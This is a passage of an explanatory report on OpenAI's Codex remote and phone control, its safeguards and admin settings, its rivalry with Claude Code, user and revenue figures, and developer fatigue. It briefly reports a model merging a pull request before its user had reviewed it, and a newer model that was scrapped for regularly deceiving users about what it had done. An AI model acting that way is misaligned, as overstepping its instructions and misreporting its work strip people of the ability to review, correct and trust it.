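If the check in step 2 fails, Codex refuses to unlock the Mac and asks the user to do it manually. Other apps can't use the plug-in to unlock the computer.

MacRumors describes a picture posted by OpenAI that shows the cover with the words "Codex is Using Your Mac". heise online's *OpenAI Codex controls Mac even in locked state* says Codex should have access to all screens, which seems to be a garbled version of the rule about covering them.

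These safeguards protect the Mac against someone in the same room, such as a colleague walking past the desk. They do much less against someone who has stolen the phone, because the feature is meant to accept tasks from a paired phone. Without locked use, the lock screen would keep the thief out of the Mac's desktop apps, though Codex could still work with files and run commands.

Codex can't operate terminal apps or approve the Mac's security and privacy prompts, but someone who stole the phone would receive its requests to use other apps and could approve them.

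OpenAI advises users to stay present when Codex deals with payments, passwords or account settings, but people turn on locked use because they're away from their Mac. Testing an app that Codex is building would be a sensible job for a locked Mac, but anything involving a bank account should wait until the owner is back.

### What a company can control

An employer can require single sign-on, where staff log in through the company's own system, and multi-factor login, which needs a second proof of identity. OpenAI's Business plan includes both. An administrator may also have to permit remote control, either for the whole workspace or for particular roles. Custom roles are available on Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans, according to OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT*, so smaller companies on Business have less precise control. Even with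 permission, each computer must be set to let other devices find and control it.

Since June 13, administrators have been able to block remote control more firmly with `allow_remote_control`, one of Codex's managed settings. Setting it to `false` blocks pairing and connections even if the employee has already turned remote control on. Codex reads the setting when it starts, so a computer that is already running probably needs a restart before the block takes effect. Setting it to `true` permits remote control but doesn't turn it on.

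Locked use is harder to withdraw. Administrators can stop employees from enabling it, but OpenAI says this doesn't affect Macs where locked use is already on. A company that changes its mind would have to turn it off on those Macs or block Codex from operating desktop apps altogether. The company could also limit Codex to a few approved apps, and employees can't override that limit by approving a request.

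Logs can help a company find out what happened after a phone goes missing. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes exporting records of prompts, approval decisions and command results to a company's own monitoring system. The records would show that someone approved a push at 3 p.m., but they can't by themselves prove who was holding the phone.

Harmonic Security's *Securing Codex Best Practice* warns that mobile access, remote connections, SSH and cloud tasks don't share one control or one set of audit records. Harmonic sells security products, so it benefits when companies worry about this, but OpenAI's own help pages also describe separate permissions for local and cloud work. Employees may still be able to start Codex tasks from a phone after an administrator turns off phone control, because Codex Cloud has its own setting.

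### Disclosed flaws and incidents

OpenAI's release notes from October 27 to November 18, 2026, collected in Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), don't identify any vulnerability in Codex Remote, and OpenAI's guides to the feature and the press reports on it don't describe a break-in through it. This is weak evidence that the feature is secure, since the notes cover only a small part of its life and companies often announce security flaws elsewhere.

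Codex version 0.170.0, released on November 18, fixed a fault that could remove existing sandbox restrictions when permissions changed or when one thread started another. OpenAI doesn't link the fault to phone control or report that it harmed anyone. But people who control a computer from a phone rely on the sandbox to contain mistakes they can't see, so they have good reason to keep Codex on the host up to date.

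## How did the launch fit into OpenAI's competition with Claude Code?

OpenAI was catching up with Anthropic, which had let people steer Claude Code on their own computers from a phone since February 2026. The launch came in a week when the two companies were also competing on price. Codex's reported weekly users later rose from about 4 million to more than 40 million, but OpenAI changed what it counted during that time, and most of the rise came after a new model and a merger with ChatGPT in July.

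### Claude Code had phone access first

Claude Code already had two kinds of phone access when Codex launched in the ChatGPT app, though some reports of the launch said it had none. Engadget dates the first kind to the autumn of 2025, presumably meaning sessions that run on Anthropic's machines. The Hacker News commenter who started tasks while walking the dog was using such sessions in January.

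The second kind, Remote Control, came out on February 24, 2026 and works with a Claude Code session on the user's own computer. According to a summary on Briefly, it began as a research preview for Pro and Max subscribers. By late May it also covered Team and Enterprise plans, although an administrator had to turn it on first.

Anthropic's *Continue local sessions from any device with Remote Control* explains how to continue an open Claude Code session on another device. The programmer types `/remote-control`, and Claude Code shows a link and a QR code. Scanning the code opens the same conversation in the Claude app. The programmer can then type on either device while Claude keeps using the computer's files and tools. The computer makes only outgoing connections to Anthropic's servers, which pass the messages along, much like OpenAI's relay. Claude can send the phone an alert when it finishes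 a long task or needs a decision.

Remote Control also requires the computer to stay awake. If the computer goes to sleep, Claude stops working until it wakes and the session reconnects. Closing the terminal ends the session. The session also ends if the computer is awake but loses its network connection for more than about ten minutes, and someone then has to start a new one at the computer.

### The two products in mid-May 2026

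The Claude Code column follows Anthropic's documentation as it stood on May 25, eleven days after the Codex launch.

| | Codex from the ChatGPT app | Claude Code with Remote Control |
|---|---|---|
| Where the work runs | On a Mac, or on a remote machine that the Mac reaches over SSH | On the computer running Claude Code |
| Setup | Pair the phone through the Codex app on the Mac | Turn on Remote Control for one session, or in the settings for all of them |
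| Starting new tasks | From the phone, on any connected host | From the phone, if the computer is running Remote Control in server mode |
| Several sessions | The phone lists all threads | One per running copy of Claude Code, or up to 32 by default in server mode |
| Approvals | Requests appear on the phone, where the user answers them | Claude can alert the phone when it needs a decision, and the user can reply there |
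| Operating systems | iOS or Android, with a Mac as host | iOS, Android or any browser, with no Mac requirement for the computer |
| Plans | All, including Free and Go | Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise |

In server mode, the user runs `claude remote-control` in a project folder and leaves it waiting for connections. Anthropic also had Dispatch, which let people send a new task to their computer by messaging the Claude app. Dispatch worked through Claude's desktop app and needed separate pairing.

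The table leaves out two differences that matter for safety. Codex's sandbox was on by default, while Remote Control's server mode started with its sandbox off. Codex also required users to pair the phone with the host, whereas anyone signed in to the right Claude account could open an active Remote Control session from the list in the app.

Anthropic later addressed the second problem with Trusted Devices, an optional beta feature described in its November 2026 documentation. The feature limits Remote Control to devices the user has enrolled and requires either a sign-in within the past 18 hours or a fresh check such as Face ID. By then, users could also pick a model from the phone, send photos and files to the session, and start Remote Control from the desktop app.

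### More than remote control of a single task?

OpenAI said in its launch post that the new feature did more than let people "remotely control a single task or dispatch new tasks to your computer." Anthropic's two features were called Remote Control and Dispatch, so the comparison was almost certainly deliberate.

Suppose the programmer has three jobs under way on a Mac: the settings-page fix, a software upgrade and some documentation. With Codex, pairing the phone once gives access to all three, and the programmer can also open an older thread or start a new one. With Claude Code running in three terminal windows, the programmer has to switch on Remote Control in each one before leaving, or the phone can't reach that window.

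That is an advantage for Codex, but a smaller one than OpenAI implied. A single setting in Claude Code turns on Remote Control for every session. Server mode handles many sessions at once and lets the user start new ones from the phone. A user who had set these up could already do most of what OpenAI announced, and could also do it from a browser on Windows or Linux.

Codex's phone feature was easier to use because one app combined functions that Anthropic had spread over several commands and features. The phrase "more than a single task" was therefore a fair comparison with an ordinary Remote Control session, but it was misleading about Claude Code as a whole. Of the two, only Codex's feature had a free plan.

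Neither company kept a lead in any one area for long. Codex had a Windows host by the end of May, and later additions to Remote Control closed several of Claude Code's gaps.

### Prices and offers that week

On May 13, the day before the phone launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said companies that signed up within 30 days would get two months of Codex free. OpenAI's developer account described the offer more narrowly. Its post, as reproduced by traeai, said the offer was for eligible enterprise customers who switched to Codex and covered new users.

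Less than an hour after Altman's offer, Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% until July 13, as ProPakistani (2026) reported. A week earlier, it had doubled the five-hour usage limits for Pro and Max subscribers. Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026) linked that increase to a deal for all the computing capacity of SpaceX's data centre in Memphis.

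Yet Axios mentioned reports of Anthropic raising prices. The most likely reason is another announcement Anthropic made on May 13. Anthropic said that from June 15, "programmatic" use of Claude would no longer count against a subscription's normal limits and would instead draw on a separate monthly credit. Programmatic use includes scripts and automated jobs that run Claude without a person typing, as well as outside apps built on Anthropic's agent software. The credit is $20 on the Pro plan and $100 or $200 on the two Max plans, according to gihyo.jp (2026).

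Whether this was a price rise depended on how someone used Claude. A programmer who typed requests into Claude Code in a terminal paid the same subscription as before and, for two months, got higher limits. A script that ran Claude all night had been drawing on a subscription allowance that The Decoder calls heavily subsidised. It would now draw on the credit at full API rates, the prices Anthropic charges developers for direct access to its models, and could use it up quickly.

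The change also affected people who used Claude through another company's product. The code editor company Zed (2026) published an explanation the next day because its users found the details hard to follow.

Companies had a related worry, that their Claude bills would be hard to predict. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* puts the new monthly seat prices at $10 for Claude's chat app and $20 for Claude Code. Anthropic presented the lower seat prices as a benefit, but Forrester argues that a customer's bill now depends mainly on how much its staff and their agents consume. A finance department might reasonably prefer two free months of Codex.

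Axios argued that OpenAI was subsidising computing power to increase use, and that it cuts prices to take market share while Anthropic raises them when demand surges. There is plenty of evidence for the claim about OpenAI. In February it had opened Codex to Free and Go users and doubled the limits on paid plans. It later offered business customers $100 in credits for each new team member with a Codex-only seat, up to $500 per team, according to OpenAI. Giving free users phone access fit the same pattern.

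Anthropic was also raising limits for most subscribers in the same fortnight, and it sometimes made generous offers before OpenAI did. Willison (2026) notes in *Codex for Open Source* that on February 27 Anthropic announced six free months of its $200-a-month plan for maintainers of popular open-source projects. OpenAI made a comparable offer the following week. Both companies were giving subscribers more usage than the same money would have bought at API rates, but Anthropic had started to limit who could benefit.

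### From 3 million users to over 40 million

OpenAI has often published user milestones for Codex. The last column below shows the increase since the previous row divided by the number of days. These figures are rough because the milestones are rounded, and several are given only as "more than" a number.

| Date in 2026 | Reported weekly users | Products counted | Average gain per day |
|---|---|---|---|
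| Early April | 3 million | Codex | – |
| April 21 | Over 4 million | Codex | 70,000 |
| End of May | Over 5 million | Codex | 25,000 |
| July 12 | 6 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | 25,000 |
| July 21 | 10 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | 440,000 |
| About August 21 | 20 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | 320,000 |
| Mid-October | Over 40 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | 350,000 |

The April and May figures are OpenAI's own. It reported 3 million at the start of April, and its *Scaling Codex to enterprises worldwide* (2026) gave the April 21 figure. On June 2, its *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) said Codex had passed 5 million. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) dates that milestone to the end of May and gives the two July dates.

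For August, *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅), cites a post by Codex's head, Thibault Sottiaux, and internal OpenAI data obtained by CNBC. The latest figure, over 40 million, is from an October feature by the technology publication Every, which interviewed six people involved in building Codex. 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026) summarises that feature in Chinese.

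### What changed in July

On July 9, OpenAI merged the Codex app into the ChatGPT desktop app, released the GPT-5.6 model, and launched ChatGPT Work, its agent for office tasks such as building spreadsheets and presentations. macOS still identifies the merged app as `com.openai.codex`, so technically OpenAI added ChatGPT to the Codex app.

ChatGPT Work and Codex shared one usage allowance. OpenAI also combined them in its public user counts, so the figures from July onwards are a poor guide to coding use. An accountant who asks ChatGPT Work to reconcile two spreadsheets counts as one user, and so does a programmer who runs Codex all week.

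Sottiaux described the 20 million in August as Codex users, but in the data CNBC obtained, about the same number covered OpenAI's coding and work agents together.

OpenAI didn't say how many of the 10 million users in July used Codex, or how many had only tried the new Work mode in an app they already had. 字母榜 complained at the time in *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) that nobody outside the company could tell what the number meant. The Next Web also noted that the number didn't measure paying customers or how many agents people ran.

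In June, office workers and other "knowledge workers" already made up about a fifth of Codex users, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as that of developers. OpenAI later reported that, among enterprise customers, weekly Codex users had grown 108-fold in legal departments since February, compared with fivefold in engineering. The legal figure probably reflects the small number of lawyers using Codex in February as much as the number using it now.

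### More users for OpenAI, more revenue for Anthropic

Anthropic doesn't seem to publish a matching weekly user count for Claude Code. An earlier Huxiu article, *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026), reported that Codex had less than 25% as many weekly users as Claude Code in the first quarter of 2026. Codex has very likely closed much of that gap, but no public figures show whether more programmers use it than Claude Code.

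Anthropic was ahead on revenue in the summer. It said in February that Claude Code's annualized revenue was over $2.5 billion. TickerTrends, a data-tracking firm, later estimated the figure at $15.1 billion on August 10, compared with $8.8 billion for Codex. By the same estimates, Claude Code's lead had shrunk from 2.4 times Codex's revenue to 1.7 times in five weeks.

The Codex estimate needs a lot of caution because TickerTrends assumed that Codex accounts for a fixed 45% of its estimate of OpenAI's business revenue. Codex's estimated growth of 20.8% in four weeks is therefore the estimated growth of OpenAI's business revenue as a whole, and can't show that Codex was growing faster than OpenAI's other business products.

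The figures for the companies' total revenue are more reliable. Huxiu's August article, citing financial data obtained by The Wall Street Journal, reports second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion for Anthropic and $6.7 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue exceeded OpenAI's for the first time that quarter. The comparison is inexact because the two companies count sales through cloud partners differently, but the gap is large.

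Users and revenue rank the rivals differently mainly because some users pay far more than others. Ten people who try Codex once a week on the Free plan add ten to OpenAI's count and no subscription revenue. One engineer whose employer spends $500 a month on Claude Code adds one user and $6,000 a year. (The $500 is invented.)

Reports from companies suggest that Claude Code has many customers of the second kind. Weave, which tracks more than 200 businesses, found that Claude Code's cost per user more than doubled in the first half of 2026 while active users tripled. At the software company Workato, Claude Code accounted for 80% of AI coding tool use and Codex for 20%. Both examples, which Huxiu cites from The Information, show that higher costs hadn't driven these customers away by July.

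Anthropic also earns most of its money by selling access to its models. When a programmer uses Claude inside Cursor or GitHub Copilot, two rival coding products, Anthropic gets paid, but the programmer isn't counted as a Claude Code user.

OpenAI has an advantage in numbers because it can offer Codex to people who already use ChatGPT. Friar (2026) says in *The Work Now Within Reach* that OpenAI's products reach more than a billion people a week. Forty million would be at most 4% of them. Few of the rest are likely to become heavy users of a coding agent, but a small share of a billion people is enough to raise the weekly count substantially.

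Some of the growth appears to be turning into revenue. CNBC's data showed OpenAI's business revenue growing by about 50% between the start of the third quarter and late August, compared with 35% for the company as a whole. How much of this growth came from Codex isn't public.

### Did phone access bring in users?

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published figures on phone use alone, such as how many people have paired a phone or how many approvals they give from one. The next best evidence is the timing of the milestones, which gives little reason to think the phone drove Codex's growth.

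Codex passed 4 million weekly users more than three weeks before anyone could control it from a phone, having just added a million in two weeks. The next million took about 40 days, a period that includes the phone launch. The million after that took about as long, even though Codex Remote became generally available midway through. Any effect of phone access on user growth is too small to see in figures this coarse.

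The jump in users came after July 9. Sottiaux announced 6 million users on July 12 and 7 million about 24 hours later, according to 董 in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. Traffic in the first 48 hours was about twice the previous peak. To handle the load, OpenAI had to cut the amount of text the model could consider at once from 372,000 tokens (roughly word fragments) to 272,000.

The causes of the growth in users are hard to separate, because the new model, the merger and ChatGPT Work arrived together while OpenAI was also loosening usage limits. When it reached 6 million users, OpenAI reset everyone's allowance and temporarily removed the five-hour limit on the Plus, Business and Pro plans. At 7 million it gave every user a reset to save for later, and it reset allowances again at 8 and 9 million. Each of these offers made it easier to keep using the agents, which probably helped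 OpenAI reach the next milestone. Anthropic responded within hours of the 7 million announcement by extending a discount on its Claude Fable 5 model and again offering 50% more weekly use of Claude Code.

The earlier growth has several plausible causes too. Huxiu's June article credits better models, the desktop app that OpenAI released in February, free allowances, new abilities such as operating other applications, and the move into ChatGPT's mobile app, but it doesn't try to measure how much each contributed. The desktop app and the February model came out more than three months before the phone launch. By May 6, eight days before that launch, Every's *OpenAI Flips the Script* (2026) had already described Codex as ahead of Claude Code in functionality, "at least for now".

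Phone control would probably have a modest effect on the weekly user count. At launch, people needed the Codex app on a Mac before they could connect a phone, and anyone who had used Codex on that Mac during the week was already counted. Answering an approval request while away from the Mac would make that person more productive without adding a user.

Phone access could still have helped OpenAI win users from Claude Code or keep some of its own from leaving. A developer who relied on Claude Code's Remote Control would have had one less reason to stay with Anthropic after May 14, especially if OpenAI had just offered their employer two free months.

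## Did phone access free developers from their computers?

Phone access only partly freed developers from their computers. Since May 2026, they have been able to answer Codex from anywhere with a phone signal, so they don't have to sit at the computer in case the agent needs an answer. But the host computer still has to stay awake, which is a problem if it's a laptop carried in a backpack. The developers who describe the most freedom run their agents on a machine that stays at home. Developers also still have to answer the agent, and can now end up doing so in their personal time.

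### What users reported

Some people had trouble connecting at first. Around the day Windows support arrived, a user in Singapore found that the phone showed the PC as connected but listed no threads, according to *Codex Windows remote control connected but mobile app shows blank* (2026), a discussion on OpenAI's forum. Another user, with an Android phone and a Windows 11 PC, scanned the QR code for Android and got a link that opened nothing, but scanning the iPhone code with the same phone worked. OpenAI's support staff promised to tell the engineers about the broken code, but the discussion doesn't record a fix for either fault.

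The advice in the forum was to update both apps, sign out and in again, and restart the PC. If an approval request doesn't appear on the phone, OpenAI suggests checking the account, then scanning the QR code again or restarting setup from the host. Many of these steps require someone at the computer, so a developer who discovers the fault while away may be unable to fix it until they return.

Longer first-hand accounts are more positive. In *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT for iOS with Customizable Widgets*, an August article on the Apple site MacStories, Viticci calls himself a huge fan of Codex Remote. He considers it the only intuitive, full-featured way to start new work on a Mac from an iPhone or iPad. He was surprised that Anthropic, which had remote control first, hadn't matched it. Remote voice, which lets someone talk to Codex through the iPhone while Codex directs threads on the Mac, impressed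 him too.

Willison uses Codex Remote to run coding agents on several machines from his phone. Sometimes a machine needs an API key, a secret code that lets a program use a paid service, but he doesn't like pasting keys into a conversation with an agent. Instead, he tells Codex to run a plugin that opens a web page served by that machine, where he types the key. This keeps the key out of the chat, although Codex can still fetch it when a command needs it.

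Other keen users hardly seem to need the phone. *How I'm using Codex and ChatGPT on my Mac* (9to5Mac, 2026) is by a non-programmer who had used Codex daily since May and built several Mac apps with it, including one on the App Store. He doesn't mention phone control. He may have left it out because the article is about his Mac, but phone control wasn't what made Codex useful to him.

These accounts show that phone control works well for some people and how they use it. They don't show how common the faults were, since people visit a support forum when something breaks. They also don't show how many users like the feature as much as Viticci, who writes about apps for a living. None of these users reports how much time they spent at a desk before and after May.

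### Computers that stay on

Developers who want to close the laptop have to run Codex somewhere else, such as a desktop at home, a company server or a rented machine in a data centre. Renting became much easier on June 25 with the plugin for DigitalOcean. According to DigitalOcean's announcement, it works like this:

1. The user installs the plugin in Codex and signs in to DigitalOcean.
2. The user types a request such as `@DigitalOcean create a new remote machine`.
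3. Codex creates the machine from a template that already includes Codex and common programming tools. It also generates an SSH key on the user's own computer.
4. When the machine is ready, Codex provides a link to its connection settings, where the user finishes the job.

The user can then move an existing thread from the laptop to the rented machine. A programmer could start the settings-page fix at a desk, hand it over and leave. But Railway, another cloud company, says its setup for Codex doesn't copy the user's project or move an existing chat, so the user has to put the code on the machine and start a new chat.

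DigitalOcean also advertises control from a phone, but the phone must connect through a Mac or PC running the desktop app, so closing the laptop can cut off access. Happier, which makes a competing tool, uses this limitation to promote its own. Codex Cloud doesn't need a computer in between.

Another reason for companies to move agents off laptops is to control what the agents can access. When OpenAI announced that it would buy Ona, it said Ona's technology would let agents work inside a customer's own cloud, where the customer can limit the agents' credentials and log their activity.

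The main choices compare as follows:

| Where Codex runs | Cost | Files and logins | What a mistake can damage | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Nothing extra | Already there | The owner's files and accounts | Little, but the owner must keep it awake |
| Home desktop | Electricity, plus the computer if the owner needs to buy one | Whatever the owner copies over or signs in to | The same as on a laptop, unless Codex runs in a virtual machine | The owner does it all |
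| Company server | The employer pays | Whatever the employer allows | Company systems within its reach | The employer's technical staff |
| Rented machine | An hourly charge until the user deletes it | Whatever the user puts there | The machine and any account it can use | The provider looks after the hardware, the user the software |

Suppose a rented machine costs five cents an hour and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour (both prices are invented). The machine costs $36 if it exists for a 30-day month. It would cost only $8 for 20 eight-hour days, but the user would have to delete it every evening and set it up again every morning, which defeats the purpose. A desktop that draws 60 watts around the clock uses about 43 kilowatt-hours a month, which costs just under $9. The desktop is probably cheaper for someone who already has a spare one, as long as nothing breaks while they're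 away.

### One developer's setup

Denicola runs his agents in a virtual machine on his home desktop. He already left the desktop on all the time, so the virtual machine added little to his costs. He connects to it from his laptop through the ChatGPT app and Tailscale, a service that links a person's devices into a private network. The ChatGPT app handles laptop disconnections well, but he found that remote sessions started in Claude's desktop app failed when he closed the app.

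He describes noticing a bug in a project's live website while showing it to someone at a party. On the train home he asks the agent to fix the bug and scrolls through social media while it works. His phone gets an alert with a link to a private preview of the corrected site. Once he is satisfied, he tells the agent to open a pull request, skims the diff and merges it from the phone. The fix is usually live before he reaches his station.

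To make this run smoothly, Denicola has switched off the sandbox and approval requests. He has also given the agents administrator rights on the virtual machine and access to his GitHub account. The virtual machine gives the desktop's own files some protection, but it can't protect a GitHub account that the agents are signed in to. He says the arrangement isn't safe. An agent could delete his projects on GitHub, publish his secrets or reply to people in his name.

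So far he has had one notable accident. He told GPT-5.6 Sol to send a pull request and "get it merged to main", meaning after he had reviewed it, but the model merged the change before he returned. His instruction was ambiguous at best. With Codex's default settings, the model would have had to ask before connecting to GitHub, giving him a chance to delay the merge.

Denicola could give the agents a GitHub login with fewer permissions, but he hasn't found that worth the trouble. He pushes his work to GitHub early and often, so he would lose little if his virtual machine were wrecked. This approach seems reasonable for personal projects, but it would be unwise for an employer's code, where a mistaken merge could reach customers.

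### Dots

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI introduced dots, personal agents that keep working between conversations and have their own cloud computers. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and decides what it may do without asking. Dots can schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. They launched first on the more expensive Pro and Business Premium plans, but not for Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

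At first users had to create a dot on a computer, but by October 10 they could do it on a phone, according to *OpenAI dots全面登陆手机，开口指挥Codex干活了* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Dots could already give work to Codex, and the same update made them better at deciding whether to continue an old thread or start a new one. A dot can look up earlier chats and threads, so the user has less to explain. In a demonstration, a dot waits for Codex to finish a change, tells it to open a pull request and summarises what the user needs to review.

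In the case of the settings-page bug, the programmer could tell the dot that the alerts switch still doesn't save, and the dot would find the old thread and pass the job to Codex. The programmer would still have to decide what the dot may do on its own, answer approval requests and read the diff before it reaches other people.

The programmer would also be relying on one agent's summary of another agent's work, and users have reason to check such summaries. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the day before the launch that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. Dots use the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI says is much better aligned, but the diff and the test results are still better evidence than either agent's description of them.

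A dot's computer stays awake, but it doesn't contain the user's files. A hands-on review on MacStories found that the dot could use the reviewer's files and apps only after he gave it access to his Mac, and only while the ChatGPT app was open there. Work that depends on local files therefore still requires leaving a computer on.

People may soon have more of these agents to look after. Bonifacic (2026) reported at the launch, in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, that users would be able to control several dots. A dot can coordinate some of the work, so its owner should have fewer small questions to answer. But it can also start work the owner would never have got round to, and that work needs checking too.

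### Tired by eleven in the morning

The day after the phone launch, Semafor predicted that people would be connected to teams of agents around the clock, as they already are to their phones. On October 28, OpenAI began letting some American users exchange text messages with their dots, which can text first when they have an update. Agents that send texts are harder to get away from after work than agents in a desktop app.

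Heavy users were already complaining of exhaustion at their desks. In *Compressed Cognition*, Tornhill says he can usually keep up with coding agents for a couple of hours before he needs a break. He used to spread decisions about a program's design over several days, with slower work in between that let him recover. Agents do the slower work in minutes, so he now makes those decisions one after another. Each question, diff or failed test also gives him another reason to interrupt himself.

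Tornhill supports this with a study of judges, who gave fewer favourable rulings as a session wore on and more again after a break. Other researchers dispute that fatigue explains the pattern, because the order of the cases wasn't random. Tornhill's own experience is better evidence, and other developers describe the same thing. Willison says running four agents on four problems can leave him "wiped out for the day" by 11 a.m., even when he doesn't review everything they do. Fowler (2026) writes in *Fragments* that he has seen several of the developers most involved with AI run into limits of mental endurance. O'Reilly's *Burnout and cognitive debt* reports that the programmer Steve Yegge recommends working with agents for at most four or five hours a day.

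The main complaint seems to be denser, more tiring work rather than longer hours. Arora, a Smartsheet employee, says in Stack Overflow's *Coding agents are giving everyone decision fatigue* (2026) that "the hours haven't changed, but the density of work has". Atomic Object's *With AI Agents, Attention is the New Bottleneck*, a developer's own account, also describes fatigue rather than extra hours, with some very productive afternoons more tiring than a full day of writing code by hand.

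All of these people chose to write or speak about the problem, and most of them use agents far more than the typical Codex customer, who runs one at a time. They also describe tiredness from intensive work with agents, not from answering a phone. No study appears to have compared the working hours of developers with and without phone access to an agent, so any effect on evenings and weekends is still a guess. The phone could plausibly make the tiredness worse, because Tornhill's remedy is to take breaks from the agents earlier than seems necessary, and approval requests on a phone could interrupt those breaks.

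### Time away from the desk

The phone could also make the work less tiring by spreading the decisions out again. A developer who hands over one long task and goes for a walk might get two questions in an hour, instead of sitting at the desk reacting to everything the agent does. Tornhill limits himself to one long-running task that he only monitors and another that he concentrates on. The long-running task would suit a phone well. He also thinks many of the best ideas come to people when they are away from their laptops.

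Denicola's train journey is the clearest example of gained flexibility. He fixed a bug from his phone in time he would otherwise have spent scrolling, and still did much of the scrolling. Without the phone, he would have had to remember the bug and fix it at a computer when he got home. For a parent at an ice rink, the gain may simply be that they can answer the agent's question in a few seconds while lacing skates. Viticci can start a job from an iPad when he thinks of it, without going to his Mac.

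This evidence is as anecdotal as the evidence of fatigue, and it comes from enthusiasts. People can also misjudge how AI tools affect their work. Tornhill cites a trial in which experienced developers believed the tools had made them 20% faster when they had become 19% slower. The trial predates today's agents, so the 19% figure probably no longer applies, but developers who feel that phone access has freed up their evenings could be similarly mistaken.

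Some developers have gained freedom by reducing how often the agent needs their input. Ian Johnson, whose work Fowler describes, spent two months approving every edit and command that Claude Code proposed on an old, untested codebase. The results were good, but he was still doing most of the thinking. After he added tests and other automatic checks, he could let the agent do more on its own and review what it produced. Adding those checks took far more effort than pairing a phone, but a phone only makes the agent's questions quicker to answer and doesn't reduce their number.

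Answering Codex quickly from a phone saves little time if the programmer won't review the work until morning. Suppose a programmer gives Codex a task at 6 p.m. and goes home. At 6:20 Codex asks a question, with 40 minutes of work left. If the programmer answers at once, Codex finishes at 7:00. If the programmer answers at 9:00 the next morning, Codex finishes at 9:40. A programmer who wouldn't read the diff before 9:00 in either case loses only 40 minutes by waiting. Unless a colleague needs the fix that night, the programmer can turn off notifications until morning.
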